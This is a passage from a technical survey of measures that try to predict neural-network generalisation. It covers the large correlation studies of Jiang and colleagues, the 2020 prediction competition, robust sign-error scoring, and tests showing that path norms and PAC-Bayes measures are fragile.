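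Longer CIFAR-10 runs reproduced part of the original effect. Networks trained with the extra term were on average 10.6 points less accurate than matched networks without it. Their accuracy rose by 11.9 points after the term was removed and scheduled changes were made to the optimiser. But the runs did not consistently show a network that had memorised its training data and was merely slow to generalise. Three of the five networks memorised the data but did not fall the required ten points behind, and the other two fell behind without memorising it. On modular addition, a standard grokking task, no run showed the required delay of 3,000 steps, although three had still not generalised after 100,000 steps.

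The term may simply have interfered with learning. Its last factor, $1 - \lVert p \rVert_2^2$, is largest when a network spreads its probability evenly over the classes, so raising the bound also discourages confident predictions. Correcting for the shared part of the weights doesn't remove this problem, and the corrected bound was still more than 100 times the exact value in the modular-addition networks. The paper also tested a version that uses the gradient of exact relative flatness, but the results were inconclusive about whether flatness is necessary for generalisation.

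## Correlation studies across thousands of small networks

Most of the training experiments changed one or two settings and tracked a few measures, so their correlations might not hold when other settings change. In 2019, Jiang and colleagues varied seven settings together and compared more than 40 measures on the same networks. Sharpness was the best predictor of generalisation, and for many norms the correlation had the opposite sign to the one expected. A 2020 competition then tested new measures on networks the entrants had never seen.

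### A grid of 2,187 networks

The networks were small convolutional classifiers for CIFAR-10, made by stacking Network-in-Network blocks. Jiang and colleagues chose three values for each of seven hyperparameters, the settings a researcher fixes before training.

| Hyperparameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Batch size | 32, 64 or 128 |
| Dropout probability | 0, 0.25 or 0.5 |
| Depth | 2, 4 or 8 blocks |
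| Width | 192, 384 or 768 channels |
| Optimiser | SGD with momentum, Adam or RMSProp |
| Learning rate | three values, tuned for each optimiser |
| Weight decay | zero or one of two positive values, tuned for each optimiser |

The combinations make $3^7 = 2{,}187$ networks. Five runs of the grid on CIFAR-10 and one on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, brought the total to more than 10,000.

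Jiang and colleagues trained each network until its cross-entropy loss reached 0.01 and discarded those that never reached it. If they had used a fixed number of passes through the data, some networks would have fitted the training images more closely than others, and the training loss alone could have predicted the gap between training and test error. Even with the small differences that remained around 0.01, the training loss had a Kendall's tau of 0.149 with the gap.

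They left out data augmentation for a similar reason. Networks trained with it generalise better but often can't reach the target loss, so a measure could score well just by separating those networks from the rest. They also merged the scaling factors from batch normalisation into the weights before computing any measure, because Dinh and colleagues had objected that one can manipulate sharpness by rescaling.

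### Averaging over single changes

An overall tau compares every network with every other, which is how a measure that records only depth could reach 0.362 on these networks. Jiang and colleagues' alternative score, $\Psi$, compares only networks that differ in a single hyperparameter. For batch size, they fix the other six settings, which leaves three networks, and compute tau on those three. There are $3^6 = 729$ such groups, and the average over them is the score for batch size, $\psi_{\text{batch}}$. They do the same for the other hyperparameters and average the seven results:

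$$\psi_i = \frac{1}{729}\sum_{\text{groups}} \tau(\text{three networks differing only in } i), \qquad \Psi = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{i=1}^{7}\psi_i$$

The depth-only measure has a $\Psi$ of just 0.11. It scores well on depth but about zero on the other six hyperparameters, so even a perfect score on depth would give it a $\Psi$ of no more than $1/7 \approx 0.14$.

### A test based on information

The second test comes from causal inference. If a measure correlates with the gap only because some hyperparameter affects both, the correlation should disappear among networks with the same value of that hyperparameter.

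For each pair of networks, let $V_\mu$ record which one has the higher measure and $V_g$ which one has the larger gap. The mutual information $I$ between them is the amount by which knowing $V_\mu$ reduces the uncertainty about $V_g$. Jiang and colleagues compute it given the values of a set $S$ of hyperparameters, and divide by the uncertainty $H$ that remains about $V_g$ once those values are known:

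$$\hat{I}(S) = \frac{I(V_\mu; V_g \mid S)}{H(V_g \mid S)}$$

A measure's final score is its lowest $\hat{I}$ over all sets of at most two hyperparameters. The depth-only measure scores zero because it adds no information once depth is known.

This score does not distinguish a measure that usually orders pairs correctly from one that usually reverses them. If each network in a pair is equally likely to have the larger gap, a measure that orders 75% of pairs correctly scores 0.19, and so does one that orders 75% wrongly. The test also has limited power to identify causes. It assumes that hyperparameters affect generalisation only through some measurable property of the network, and a measure that merely reflects three hyperparameters together could still pass. Jiang and colleagues call their approach only a small step towards capturing causes.

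### Sharpness did best and many norms pointed the wrong way

The table gives the main CIFAR-10 results, with the information score multiplied by 100. The noisy oracle is a benchmark that ranks networks by their true gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points.

| Measure | Overall tau | $\Psi$ | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | −0.175 | −0.154 | 0.0 |
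| Spectral-norm bound | −0.537 | −0.434 | 3.6 |
| Distance from initialisation | −0.263 | −0.341 | 1.3 |
| Frobenius norm | 0.073 | 0.052 | 0.4 |
| Fisher–Rao norm | 0.078 | 0.154 | 0.1 |
| Variance of the gradient at the end of training | 0.311 | 0.292 | 3.3 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 2.4 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.293 | 0.360 | 2.3 |
| Worst-case sharpness bound | 0.400 | 0.398 | 2.2 |
| Magnitude-aware sharpness | 0.484 | 0.516 | 5.4 |
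| Noisy oracle | 0.714 | 0.487 | 16.4 |

The product of the layers' spectral norms, the main ingredient of the spectral-norm bound, did slightly worse on its own, with a $\Psi$ of −0.482. A larger product usually went with a smaller generalisation gap, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Flipping the sign would give the product a better $\Psi$ than worst-case sharpness, but no theory predicts the flipped relationship, so there is little reason to rely on it elsewhere. A larger distance from initialisation also went with a smaller gap, even among networks trained without weight decay.

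The scores for single hyperparameters show where each measure failed:

| Hyperparameter | Spectral-norm bound | Distance from initialisation | Path norm | Worst-case sharpness bound | Magnitude-aware sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | −0.26 | −0.32 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Dropout | −0.76 | −0.83 | 0.27 | −0.36 | 0.15 |
| Learning rate | −0.67 | −0.72 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Depth | −0.91 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
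| Optimiser | −0.13 | −0.21 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Weight decay | −0.07 | −0.67 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Width | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.27 |

More dropout usually reduced the generalisation gap but increased several of the norms and the ordinary version of worst-case sharpness. On average, the path norm changed in the same direction as the gap whichever hyperparameter was varied, but depth alone contributed more than 40% of its $\Psi$.

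To compute worst-case sharpness, Jiang and colleagues searched for the largest perturbation that kept the training error at or below 10%. The bound in the table divides the norm of the weights by the size of that perturbation. Removing the norm changed $\Psi$ only from 0.398 to 0.406. This is surprising given Neyshabur and colleagues' argument that sharpness must be combined with a norm, although stopping every network at the same loss may have removed some of the differences in scale that a norm would correct.

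Magnitude-aware sharpness scales each perturbation to the size of the weight, much as Keskar and colleagues' original measure and the later adaptive sharpness do. It was the only sharpness measure in the table to score above zero on all seven hyperparameters. Jiang and colleagues took it from a generalisation bound, but it is not itself a bound. The original bound had a $\Psi$ of −0.059, so the theory behind that bound doesn't explain the measure's success.

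A $\Psi$ of 0.516 means that magnitude-aware sharpness ordered about 76% of pairs correctly, averaged over the seven hyperparameters. That is slightly better than the noisy oracle, but the oracle's noise of two percentage points is what a researcher would get from testing a network with a 20% error rate on only 400 images. Across all pairs, the oracle does far better, with a tau of 0.714 against 0.484 for magnitude-aware sharpness.

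Magnitude-aware sharpness had an average $\Psi$ of 0.512 over the five CIFAR-10 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.006, and a similar $\Psi$ of 0.517 on SVHN. But when training stopped earlier, at a loss of 0.1 instead of 0.01, its $\Psi$ fell to 0.256 and the path norm overtook it with 0.345. The ranking of the measures therefore depends partly on how closely the networks fit their training data.

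### What the grid can establish

A study of this kind can refute a general claim more easily than it can establish one. The spectral-norm results show that a larger product of norms doesn't always mean a larger gap. The sharpness results show only that sharpness tracks the gap among small convolutional image classifiers, within the ranges that Jiang and colleagues chose. They didn't test residual networks, other kinds of data or tasks other than classification. They also didn't vary the amount of training data, and Nagarajan and Kolter found that norm-based bounds grow as that amount increases, when they should shrink.

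The choice of hyperparameter grid also affects the scores. $\Psi$ weights width and depth equally, even though depth affected the gap much more consistently. Adding or removing a hyperparameter would also change every measure's average. Later worst-case scores reveal failures that such an average can hide. Other researchers have since asked whether two measures together explain such results better than one.

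### The 2020 competition

The competition tested whether a measure worked across different architectures and datasets. Entrants wrote code that took a trained network and its training images and returned one number, which was supposed to be larger for networks with a larger gap in error. Jiang and colleagues planned eight tasks, each a collection of networks trained on one dataset. Entrants could study the networks and gaps in two public tasks, which used CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They saw only their scores for two development tasks, and nothing for the four final tasks until the competition ended.

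The final tasks used photographs of flowers, pets and clothing, as well as CIFAR-10 with data augmentation. Nearly all the networks fitted their training data almost perfectly, so ranking them by gap was practically the same as ranking by test accuracy, as *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* notes. The organisers used only the information score, averaged over the tasks and multiplied by 100. If errors were equally common in both directions, a measure that ordered 77% of pairs correctly would score about 23, and one that ordered 68% correctly about 10.

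The three best entries looked at how networks responded to their training images, not at norms or at the flatness of the loss:

- **First place.** Natekar and Sharma (2020), in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, multiplied two quantities. One is the Davies–Bouldin index, which divides the spread of each class's internal features by the distance between classes, so it is low when the classes form tight, separate clusters. The other is the network's error rate on blends of two training images from the same class.
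- **Second place.** Aithal K, Kashyap and Subramanyam (2021), in *Robustness to Augmentations as a Generalization Metric*, altered the training images, for example by flipping them or erasing a patch, and penalised networks whose predictions changed. They tuned the penalties by trial. They also tried a perturbation inspired by sharpness, but gave it no weight in their best entry.
- **Third place.** Lassance, Béthune and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Deep Learning Generalization using Label Variation in Latent Geometry Graphs*, linked blended training images that had similar internal features and measured how often the links joined different classes.

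### Scores on the hidden tasks

Measures that scored well on the public tasks often did not score well on the other tasks. The table gives each measure's average score in each phase, including measures that the teams tried but that did not determine their final ranking.

| Measure | Public tasks | Development tasks | Final tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natekar and Sharma, clustering × blended images | 16.0 | 23.9 | 22.9 |
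| Natekar and Sharma, margins on blended images | 24.2 | 38.9 | 13.9 |
| Natekar and Sharma, margins on altered images | 25.2 | 35.0 | 9.3 |
| Aithal K and colleagues, best entry | 41.8 | not reported | 10.6 |
| Lassance and colleagues, final entry | 6.3 | not tested | 10.0 |
| Lassance and colleagues, worst layer without blending | 32.6 | 0.4 | not entered |

Lassance and colleagues dropped the measure that did best on the public networks after it scored almost nothing on the development tasks. They give the second-placed team's final score as 10.16, slightly lower than the figure the team reported. They also point out that the final tasks generally had more classes and were harder, so falling scores do not by themselves prove that entrants had tuned their measures too closely to the public networks.

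But difficulty alone can't explain why the order changed. Natekar and Sharma's winning measure was the weakest of their three on both the public and the development tasks. If they had entered only the measure with the best development score, they would still have won, but with 13.9 instead of 22.9. The winning measure's score ranged from 0.0 on the public CIFAR-10 networks to 44.0 on the flower photographs. Another entrant's report, *Using noise resilience for ranking generalization of deep neural networks* (2020), also found that different measures predicted well on different tasks.

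Sharpness also performed unevenly across datasets. Natekar and Sharma reported a score of 15.9 for a sharpness baseline on the public SVHN networks but only 1.8 on the CIFAR-10 ones. In the contest forum thread *explain the baseline behavior*, charlesmartin14 (2020) reported a similar split, with scores of 10.4 and 0.5. An organiser replied that the SVHN networks, unlike the CIFAR-10 ones, resembled those in the 2019 study, where sharpness had done well.

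Doubts about the scoring also came up in the same thread. Within groups of similar CIFAR-10 networks, sharpness had rank correlations from 0.49 to 0.82, even though its score was 0.5. One possible reason is that the contest took the lowest information score over several ways of grouping the networks, so a measure that worked only within groups could still score close to zero. Training accuracy averaged 7.6 over the two public tasks, beating the sharpness baseline's 5.5. Not all the networks had reached 100%, and the small differences in fit helped predict the generalisation gap. The organiser replied that training accuracy had not predicted well on the hidden networks.

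After the contest, *On Predicting Generalization using GANs* (2021) trained a generative adversarial network, a model that produces artificial examples, on each task's training images and used its labelled output as a substitute test set. Accuracy on these artificial images predicted generalisation far better than any of the three winning teams' methods on tasks with CIFAR-10 or VGG-style networks. *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) points out that this is useful in practice but doesn't connect generalisation to any characteristic of the network.

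### Trends that reverse when groups are pooled

Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, found that the direction of a trend in the contest networks could depend on whether they grouped the networks by depth. Four invented networks show how this can happen:

| Network | Depth | Norm | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | shallow | 2.0 | 90% |
| B | shallow | 2.2 | 91% |
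| C | deep | 1.0 | 93% |
| D | deep | 1.2 | 94% |

At each depth, the network with the larger norm is more accurate. But the deep networks have smaller norms and higher accuracy than the shallow ones, so the network with the smaller norm is more accurate in four of the six possible pairs. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

Martin and Mahoney plotted test accuracy against the average logarithm of the layers' spectral norms for about 150 networks from the two public tasks. Among networks of the same depth, larger norms generally went with higher accuracy, contrary to what generalisation bounds suggest. Across all the SVHN networks, however, larger norms went with lower accuracy, so the pooled data alone would have seemed to support the theory. For the CIFAR-10 networks, larger norms went with higher accuracy both within depth groups and overall.

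In a similar case from the 2019 study, Jiang and colleagues included a variant of the spectral-norm product that ranks networks of equal depth exactly as the product does but reverses the order across depths. On SVHN its overall tau was 0.46, but its $\Psi$ was −0.12. It almost always ranked networks correctly when only depth varied, but its average correlation with generalisation was negative for each of the other six hyperparameters.

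### Measures from the weight spectrum

Martin and Mahoney's own measures need no training or test data. For each layer's weight matrix $W$ with $N$ rows, they compute the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of $W^{\top}W/N$ and fit a power law to the upper part of their distribution:

$$\rho(\lambda) \sim \lambda^{-\alpha}$$

A smaller exponent $\alpha$ means that very large eigenvalues are more common. Their theory, which draws on statistical physics, holds that training on real patterns produces such heavy tails, so a smaller $\alpha$ should indicate a better network. The exponent describes the shape of the distribution, while the largest eigenvalue describes its scale. Their AlphaHat measure combines the two over the layers:

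$$\hat{\alpha} = \sum_{l} \alpha_l \log \lambda_l^{\max}$$

In the contest networks, the average $\alpha$ fell as test accuracy rose within groups of equal depth, as the theory predicts. This trend also reversed when Martin and Mahoney pooled the SVHN networks across depths. The spectral norm was therefore better at detecting the effect of depth, while $\alpha$ was better at detecting the effects of the other hyperparameters. AlphaHat's trend did not reverse, which they think explains its earlier success.

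This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only two collections of networks. Martin and Mahoney introduced the average $\alpha$ as a measure of quality after a preliminary look at the same data, so the results for it are not an independent test. They also suspect that many of the CIFAR-10 networks were overtrained, because in most groups the networks with higher training accuracy had lower test accuracy.

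*Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (Martin, Peng and Mahoney, 2020) had earlier examined a much broader collection of hundreds of publicly available pretrained models, including image and language models. Norms correlated well with reported test accuracy among well-trained models but often could not be used to distinguish these from poorly trained ones. AlphaHat outperformed the norm-based measures. However, public models differ in many ways at once, so this comparison could not control for single hyperparameters as the contest networks allowed.

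Weights can carry much more information about accuracy than any of these formulas extract. *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020) trained predictors on simple weight statistics from a collection of 120,000 small convolutional networks, which had been trained on four datasets. The best predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.98, accounting for more than 98% of the variation in accuracy. The predictors could also rank networks trained on an unseen dataset. But they were fitted to many networks whose accuracy was already known, whereas a generalisation measure is supposed to be a formula fixed in advance.

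## Worst-case scoring and tests of small training changes

In the 2019 grid, the worst-case sharpness bound usually predicted the wrong direction of change in generalisation when dropout changed, yet its average score was among the best. Dziugaite and colleagues object to averages for this reason. They argue that a theory of generalisation should predict reasonably well in every setting it is meant to cover, so they judge each measure by the setting where it does worst. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, examined a different failure, in which a small adjustment to training changes a measure a great deal but leaves test error almost the same.

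### Sign-error and robust sign-error

Dziugaite and colleagues have the researcher first choose a family of environments, which sets the scope of the theory, and then look for a measure's worst result within that family. They don't require a measure to predict error under every conceivable change, because that would rule out even the norm in their support vector machine example, which predicts error well until someone alters the norm directly.

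An environment is a pair of training settings that differ in exactly one hyperparameter, such as a depth of two blocks in one and three in the other. The researcher trains several networks in each setting from different random seeds and compares every network from one setting with every network from the other. Let $G$ and $G'$ be the generalisation gaps of two such networks, measured in error, and $C$ and $C'$ their values on the measure. The sign-error in environment $e$ is

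$$\mathrm{SE}(e, C) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[1 - \operatorname{sgn}(G' - G)\,\operatorname{sgn}(C' - C)\big]$$

If there are no ties, the sign-error is the share of pairs in which the measure and the gap move in opposite directions. It is 0 for a measure that is always right, 0.5 for a coin toss and 1 for a measure that is always wrong. The robust sign-error is the highest sign-error in the family.

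Here is an invented measure in five environments, with 100 pairs of networks in each:

| What changes | Pairs ordered wrongly | Sign-error |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, 0.001 to 0.01 | 5 | 0.05 |
| Training examples, 25,000 to 50,000 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Width, 200 to 400 channels | 10 | 0.10 |
| Depth, 2 to 4 blocks | 0 | 0.00 |
| Depth, 4 to 5 blocks | 100 | 1.00 |

The average sign-error is 0.23, which corresponds to a $\Psi$ (the averaged score from the 2019 study) of $1 - 2 \times 0.23 = 0.54$, slightly above the 0.516 of that study's best sharpness measure. The robust sign-error is 1.0 because the measure is wrong every time depth increases from four blocks to five, which can't be seen from the average.

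Worst-case scoring is also loosely connected to causation. If a family of environments included every possible intervention, a measure that determined the generalisation gap would predict correctly in all of them, so consistent failure in any one of them would count against it. However, no experiment covers every intervention, and Dziugaite and colleagues do not claim to identify causes.

### 1.6 million comparisons

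Dziugaite and colleagues trained the same kind of small convolutional network as Jiang and colleagues. They varied five things:

- the dataset (CIFAR-10 or SVHN)
- the number of training examples (four values from 6,250 to 50,000)
- the learning rate (five values from 0.001 to 0.01)
- the depth (two to six blocks)
- the width (200 to 400 channels)

This makes 1,000 settings, each trained with ten seeds, for a total of 10,000 runs. About 300 runs failed to reach the target loss from the 2019 study with a training accuracy above 99%. All runs used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, without weight decay, dropout or data augmentation.

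There are 16,000 pairs of settings that differ in one hyperparameter, counting each pair in both directions. With 100 pairs of networks per environment, that comes to 1.6 million comparisons. The study scored 24 measures, including parameter count, margins, norms, path norms and PAC-Bayes measures. All 24 are modified versions of measures from the 2019 study. Dziugaite and colleagues corrected for the amount of data by dividing by the square root of the training-set size $m$.

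When two networks have nearly equal gaps, sampling noise in the test set determines which gap looks larger. The study therefore used a standard inequality to calculate a lower bound on the probability that each observed difference had the right sign. It ignored pairs for which this bound was below one half and gave more weight to larger differences. With 10,000 test images, the cut-off is a difference of about two percentage points. The study also excluded environments with too few usable pairs.

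This filter is cautious and probably discarded some real differences, because the standard error of the difference between two networks with a true error of 20% is only about 0.6 points. Filtering lowered the average sign-error of many measures, as one would expect if noise had been adding random mistakes, but it did not affect their worst results.

### Where the measures failed

All 24 measures had a robust sign-error of 1.0, meaning that each predicted the wrong direction for every pair of networks in at least one environment. The 100 pairs in an environment reuse the same 20 networks, so such a failure is weaker evidence than 100 independent mistakes, but it is hard to attribute to noise.

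The failures were spread unevenly across the hyperparameters. Most measures did well when only the number of training examples changed, partly because they were divided by $\sqrt{m}$. This division makes even the parameter count, which does not depend on training, fall as the training set grows, and the generalisation gap usually falls too. Some measures still failed. Products of Frobenius norms sometimes grew faster than $\sqrt{m}$, mostly in shallow, narrow networks. Nagarajan and Kolter had found the same problem through an analysis designed to look for it, whereas here a routine search for the worst environment revealed it. The average sign-errors for training-set size were usually low and might have hidden the problem.

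Norm-based measures did better than the others when the learning rate changed. The effect of depth was much harder to predict. Every measure was always wrong about it in at least one environment, and many failed in most of the depth environments, though some PAC-Bayes measures did better. One of these, magnitude-aware flatness, measures how much random noise, scaled to the size of each weight, a network tolerates before its training error exceeds 10%. It predicted well when depth increased from three blocks to four but failed completely when depth increased from four to five. Almost all of its failures on depth came from CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly.

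Width gave the least information. Only 328 of the 4,000 width environments (8.2%) passed the noise filter, because these networks already had far more weights than they needed and extra width hardly changed the generalisation gap. All the measures had a robust sign-error close to 1 on those 328. This is a real failure, but only in the unusual minority of cases where width made a measurable difference.

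The measures did better when the study was restricted to SVHN. Every measure still failed completely in at least one environment, but the path norm was now right in all the depth environments. A PAC-Bayes measure that combines the norm of the weights with flatness had a sign-error above 0.01 in only ten depth environments, all with very wide networks, low learning rates and the smallest training set. Its 16 failures on width all involved the shallowest networks, trained with high learning rates on fewer than 50,000 examples.

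### Differences from the averaged results

Scoring measures by their worst case instead of their average explains only part of the difference from the 2019 study. Sharpness predicted the effect of depth on CIFAR-10 very well in that study, but in the later one no measure did much better than chance on the same task, even on average.

The two studies trained different sets of networks. Most of the 2019 networks used dropout, for example, and some were deeper than any in the later study. Jiang and colleagues also analysed each dataset separately and did not filter out noise. A measure's average score therefore depends on which networks a researcher trains, which is a problem for anyone applying the measure to new networks.

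Some of the averaged findings did carry over. The path norm and the flatness-based PAC-Bayes measures again predicted generalisation well on average, while products of spectral norms predicted it badly. Most measures again predicted the effect of width poorly on CIFAR-10.

Jiang and colleagues' information score also takes a minimum, over sets of hyperparameters, and a conference reviewer of Dziugaite and colleagues' paper thought the two methods were very similar. Dziugaite and colleagues replied that the information score averages over all the values of a hyperparameter before taking the minimum, so good results at other depths can hide a failure between four and five blocks. The reviewer disputed that description, but said the newer method could be seen as a stronger version of the test that Jiang and colleagues used.

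### How severe the maximum is

Another reviewer asked why the worst case should be a better standard than the average, and remained unconvinced after the reply, calling the weakest-link argument "only poetically justified". A third worried that the result depends on how finely the experimenter divides the environments. This worry is reasonable, because adding environments can raise the maximum error but never lower it, so a larger experiment makes every measure look the same or worse. A measure that fails in one environment out of thousands gets the same robust sign-error as one that fails in all of them. Here all 24 measures tied at 1.0, so the headline score gives no basis for choosing between them.

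The results depend on how the comparisons are divided into environments. In an additional analysis, Dziugaite and colleagues put all the comparisons between, say, networks with two and three blocks into one environment, whatever the other hyperparameters were. Some measures then had a robust sign-error well below 1, including magnitude-aware flatness and the path norm divided by the margin. They regard this as an easier test that hides failures. The conclusion that "no measure is robust" therefore applies to narrowly defined environments.

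Besides the maximum, they report the 90th percentile of each measure's sign-errors, which is low if the measure does well in 90% of the environments. Several measures pass this easier test on SVHN. But the 90% are whichever environments the measure happened to do well in, so a researcher cannot tell from this figure whether a new network will be among them. Subfamilies that the researcher can describe beforehand, such as changes of depth on SVHN, are more useful. Even these need a test on fresh networks if the researcher found them by searching through the results.

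The measures did carry some information about the size of the gap. In a separate test, Dziugaite and colleagues fitted one line per measure to predict the gap across all 1,000 settings, choosing each line to minimise the worst error. Many measures did better than predicting the same gap for every setting, and path norms and some PAC-Bayes measures were among the best. The fit used the true gaps, so the results show what a measure could contribute with perfect calibration.

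### Large changes in a measure, small changes in error

The noise filter removes pairs of networks whose generalisation gaps are nearly equal, because the direction of the difference is unreliable. These pairs can still reveal a fault in a measure, since a good measure should hardly change when the gap hardly changes. Sign-error does not measure this, but Zhang and Louis test it directly. They call a measure fragile if minor training changes that barely affect performance substantially alter its value, its trend or how it scales with data.

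Their main example is the path norm, which is unaffected by the layer rescaling that Dinh and colleagues used to argue against sharpness. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on between 100 and 50,000 images from FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and divided the path norm by the number of training images. With stochastic gradient descent, momentum and a learning rate of 0.01, the resulting measure started at around 100,000 and fell steadily as the data grew. With the Adam optimiser at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and showed no consistent trend. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, it started between 100,000 and a million and fell by four orders of magnitude. Test error was similar in all three cases.

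The path norm also kept changing after the network had fitted every training image. Under Adam with the higher learning rate, it rose both before and after that point, while under stochastic gradient descent it slowly declined. Zhang and Louis suggest that Adam lets the scale of the outputs drift upwards once no training errors remain.

Zhang and Louis use linear regression to give a possible explanation for why the trends with data change. When many sets of weights fit the data, the training method determines which one the model ends up with. If it picks the weights with the smallest $\ell_p$ norm, for $p$ between 1 and 2, their $\ell_r$ norm changes steadily with the amount of data when $r < 2(p-1)$ and levels off when $r > 2(p-1)$. The $\ell_1$ norm therefore changes steadily when $p = 2$ but levels off when $p = 1.2$. The choice of optimiser may have a similar effect in deep networks,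 but they present this as an analogy and have not proved it for ResNet-50.

### Measures that miss the difficulty of the data

A measure can also be too stable. Zhang and Louis chose the PAC-Bayes measure that combines norm and flatness because researchers regard it as one of the most reliable:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{\lVert w \rVert^2}{4\sigma^2} + \ln\frac{m}{\delta} + 10\right)}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the largest amount of random noise on the weights that keeps the training error at or below 10%, and $1-\delta$ is the confidence level of the original bound. The measure was computed for ResNet-50 on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. Test error was lowest on MNIST, where it also fell fastest with extra data, and highest on CIFAR-10. The measure, however, had nearly the same value on all three datasets and fell at nearly the same rate. Switching from Adam to stochastic gradient descent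 raised it slightly but did not separate the datasets. A different kind of bound, based on the marginal likelihood of the data, ranked the datasets correctly.

Zhang and Louis trained ResNet-50 on 10,000 MNIST images, first with the original pixels and then with the pixels independently shuffled, which removes almost everything a network could learn. The table shows the networks they selected by cross-entropy.

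| Pixels | Optimiser | Test error | Path norm | PAC-Bayes measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | SGD with momentum | 2.2% | 2,980 | 15.4 |
| Original | Adam | 1.6% | 0.17 | 4.5 |
| Shuffled | SGD with momentum | 46.0% | 117 | 13.8 |
| Shuffled | Adam | 43.7% | 0.08 | 4.2 |

On the original images, changing the optimiser changed the path norm by a factor of about 17,000 but test error by only 0.6 percentage points. Shuffling the pixels raised test error nearly to the level of guessing, yet the path norm and the PAC-Bayes measure both fell under both optimisers. With a fully connected network, both measures rose when the pixels were shuffled, but the PAC-Bayes measure grew to only about 1.5 times its original value while test error rose from about 3% to nearly 50%.

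A tight bound can have the same weakness. Zhang and Louis examined what they describe as the tightest available bound, which Lotfi and colleagues obtained in 2022 by compressing networks. Compression raised the training error considerably, and that error made up much of the bound, which is largely why the bound was close to the compressed network's error. The complexity term, which should reflect how hard the data are to learn, hardly changed with the number of training examples.

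### An instability score

To check that they had not simply picked striking examples, Zhang and Louis also calculated an instability score for each measure. They trained three architectures on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 with seven learning rates, two optimisers, two stopping rules and eight seeds. Within each combination of dataset and architecture, they took all pairs of networks whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point. The score is

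$$\operatorname{median}\,\lvert \ln C - \ln C' \rvert$$

so raising $e$ to this power gives the factor by which the measure typically differs between two equally accurate networks. The table gives the median over the six combinations.

| Measure | Score | Typical factor |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 0 | 1 |
| Magnitude-aware flatness | 0.24 | 1.3 |
| PAC-Bayes measure with norm and flatness | 0.52 | 1.7 |
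| Product of Frobenius norms, reduced to a per-layer average | 0.65 | 1.9 |
| Path norm | 1.07 | 2.9 |
| Distance from initialisation | 1.41 | 4.1 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 46.1 | about $10^{20}$ |

A second version of the score subtracts the variation between seeds. Most of the instability remains, so it must come from changes in the hyperparameters.

The path norm is clearly unstable, but it typically differs by a factor of about three between two equally accurate networks chosen at random, far less than the factor of thousands in the most dramatic examples. The typical factor was larger for ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, where it grew from about 5 to about 50 when Zhang and Louis allowed test errors to differ by up to five points.

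The score also depends on how a researcher writes the measure. For networks of the same depth trained on the same amount of data, the product of Frobenius norms and its per-layer average rank every network identically. The product differs by a factor of $10^{20}$ and the average by a factor of two only because multiplying many layers together magnifies small differences. This instability matters when the measure's value itself is meaningful, as in a bound, but it does not affect Kendall's tau or the sign-error, which use only the order.

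### Training runs that differ only in scale

Two networks with the same test error may have learned different functions, so a measure could correctly give them different values. To rule this out, Zhang and Louis constructed pairs of training runs in which both networks compute the same function at every step.

They used networks with normalisation layers arranged so that multiplying all the trained weights $\theta$ by a positive number $c$ has no effect on the outputs. The loss then satisfies $L(c\theta) = L(\theta)$, and differentiating both sides gives

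$$\nabla L(c\theta) = \tfrac{1}{c}\nabla L(\theta)$$

Larger weights thus have smaller gradients. Suppose one network has weights $\theta$ and learning rate $\eta$, and another has weights $c\theta$ and learning rate $c^2\eta$. A step of plain gradient descent takes the second network to

$$c\theta - c^2\eta \cdot \tfrac{1}{c}\nabla L(\theta) = c\,\big(\theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta)\big)$$

This is $c$ times the first network's new weights, so the two networks still compute the same function.

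Zhang and Louis extended this to whole training runs with momentum and weight decay. One run keeps its learning rate and weight decay fixed. The other multiplies its learning rate by $\alpha^{-2}$ at each step, for a suitable $\alpha$ below 1, and adjusts its weight decay to match. After $t$ steps, the second run's weights are exactly $\alpha^{-t}$ times as large as the first's, but both runs make the same predictions. With $\alpha = 0.9999$, the weights are about 22,000 times as large after 100,000 steps. In an experiment on MNIST, test error stayed around 10% when the learning rate was made to grow faster, while PAC-Bayes measures and path norms rose by many orders of magnitude.

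This strengthens the reparameterisation objection, because the scale changes during training rather than through an adjustment to a finished network. However, few people train with an exponentially growing learning rate. With batch normalisation, merging the scaling factors into the weights, as both large studies did, also cancels the extra scale.

### Objections and the proposed audit

Some researchers would say that a measure should respond to the optimiser, because the optimiser influences which solution training finds. Zhang and Louis agree when the learned function changes in a way that matters, but they object to measures that swing widely while predictions and test error stay almost fixed. However, most of their comparisons match networks only on test error, and switching from stochastic gradient descent to Adam is not a trivial change. The paired runs are the clearest evidence because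 the paired networks compute identical functions.

Some would object that newer measures already correct for scale. Zhang and Louis answer that they tested normalised measures and still found reversals. Their instability tables include magnitude-aware PAC-Bayes measures, which were among the most stable, but not adaptive sharpness, relative flatness or the Fisher–Rao norm. The evidence is therefore much weaker against measures designed to be invariant than against raw norms.

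They ask anyone who proposes a measure to publish three checks of it. The first is to plot the measure against the learning rate and the choice of optimiser, and to report any large shift in the measure without a similar shift in test error. The second is to test whether the measure ranks datasets by difficulty or rises with the share of random labels. The third is to track the measure after training error reaches zero, when the measure should stop drifting. They also recommend designing measures that stay the same when the weights are rescaled. Passing one check is not enough, because the parameter count, for example, never changes with the optimiser or with longer training but doesn't respond to random labels either.

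## Transformers, pretrained models and shifted data

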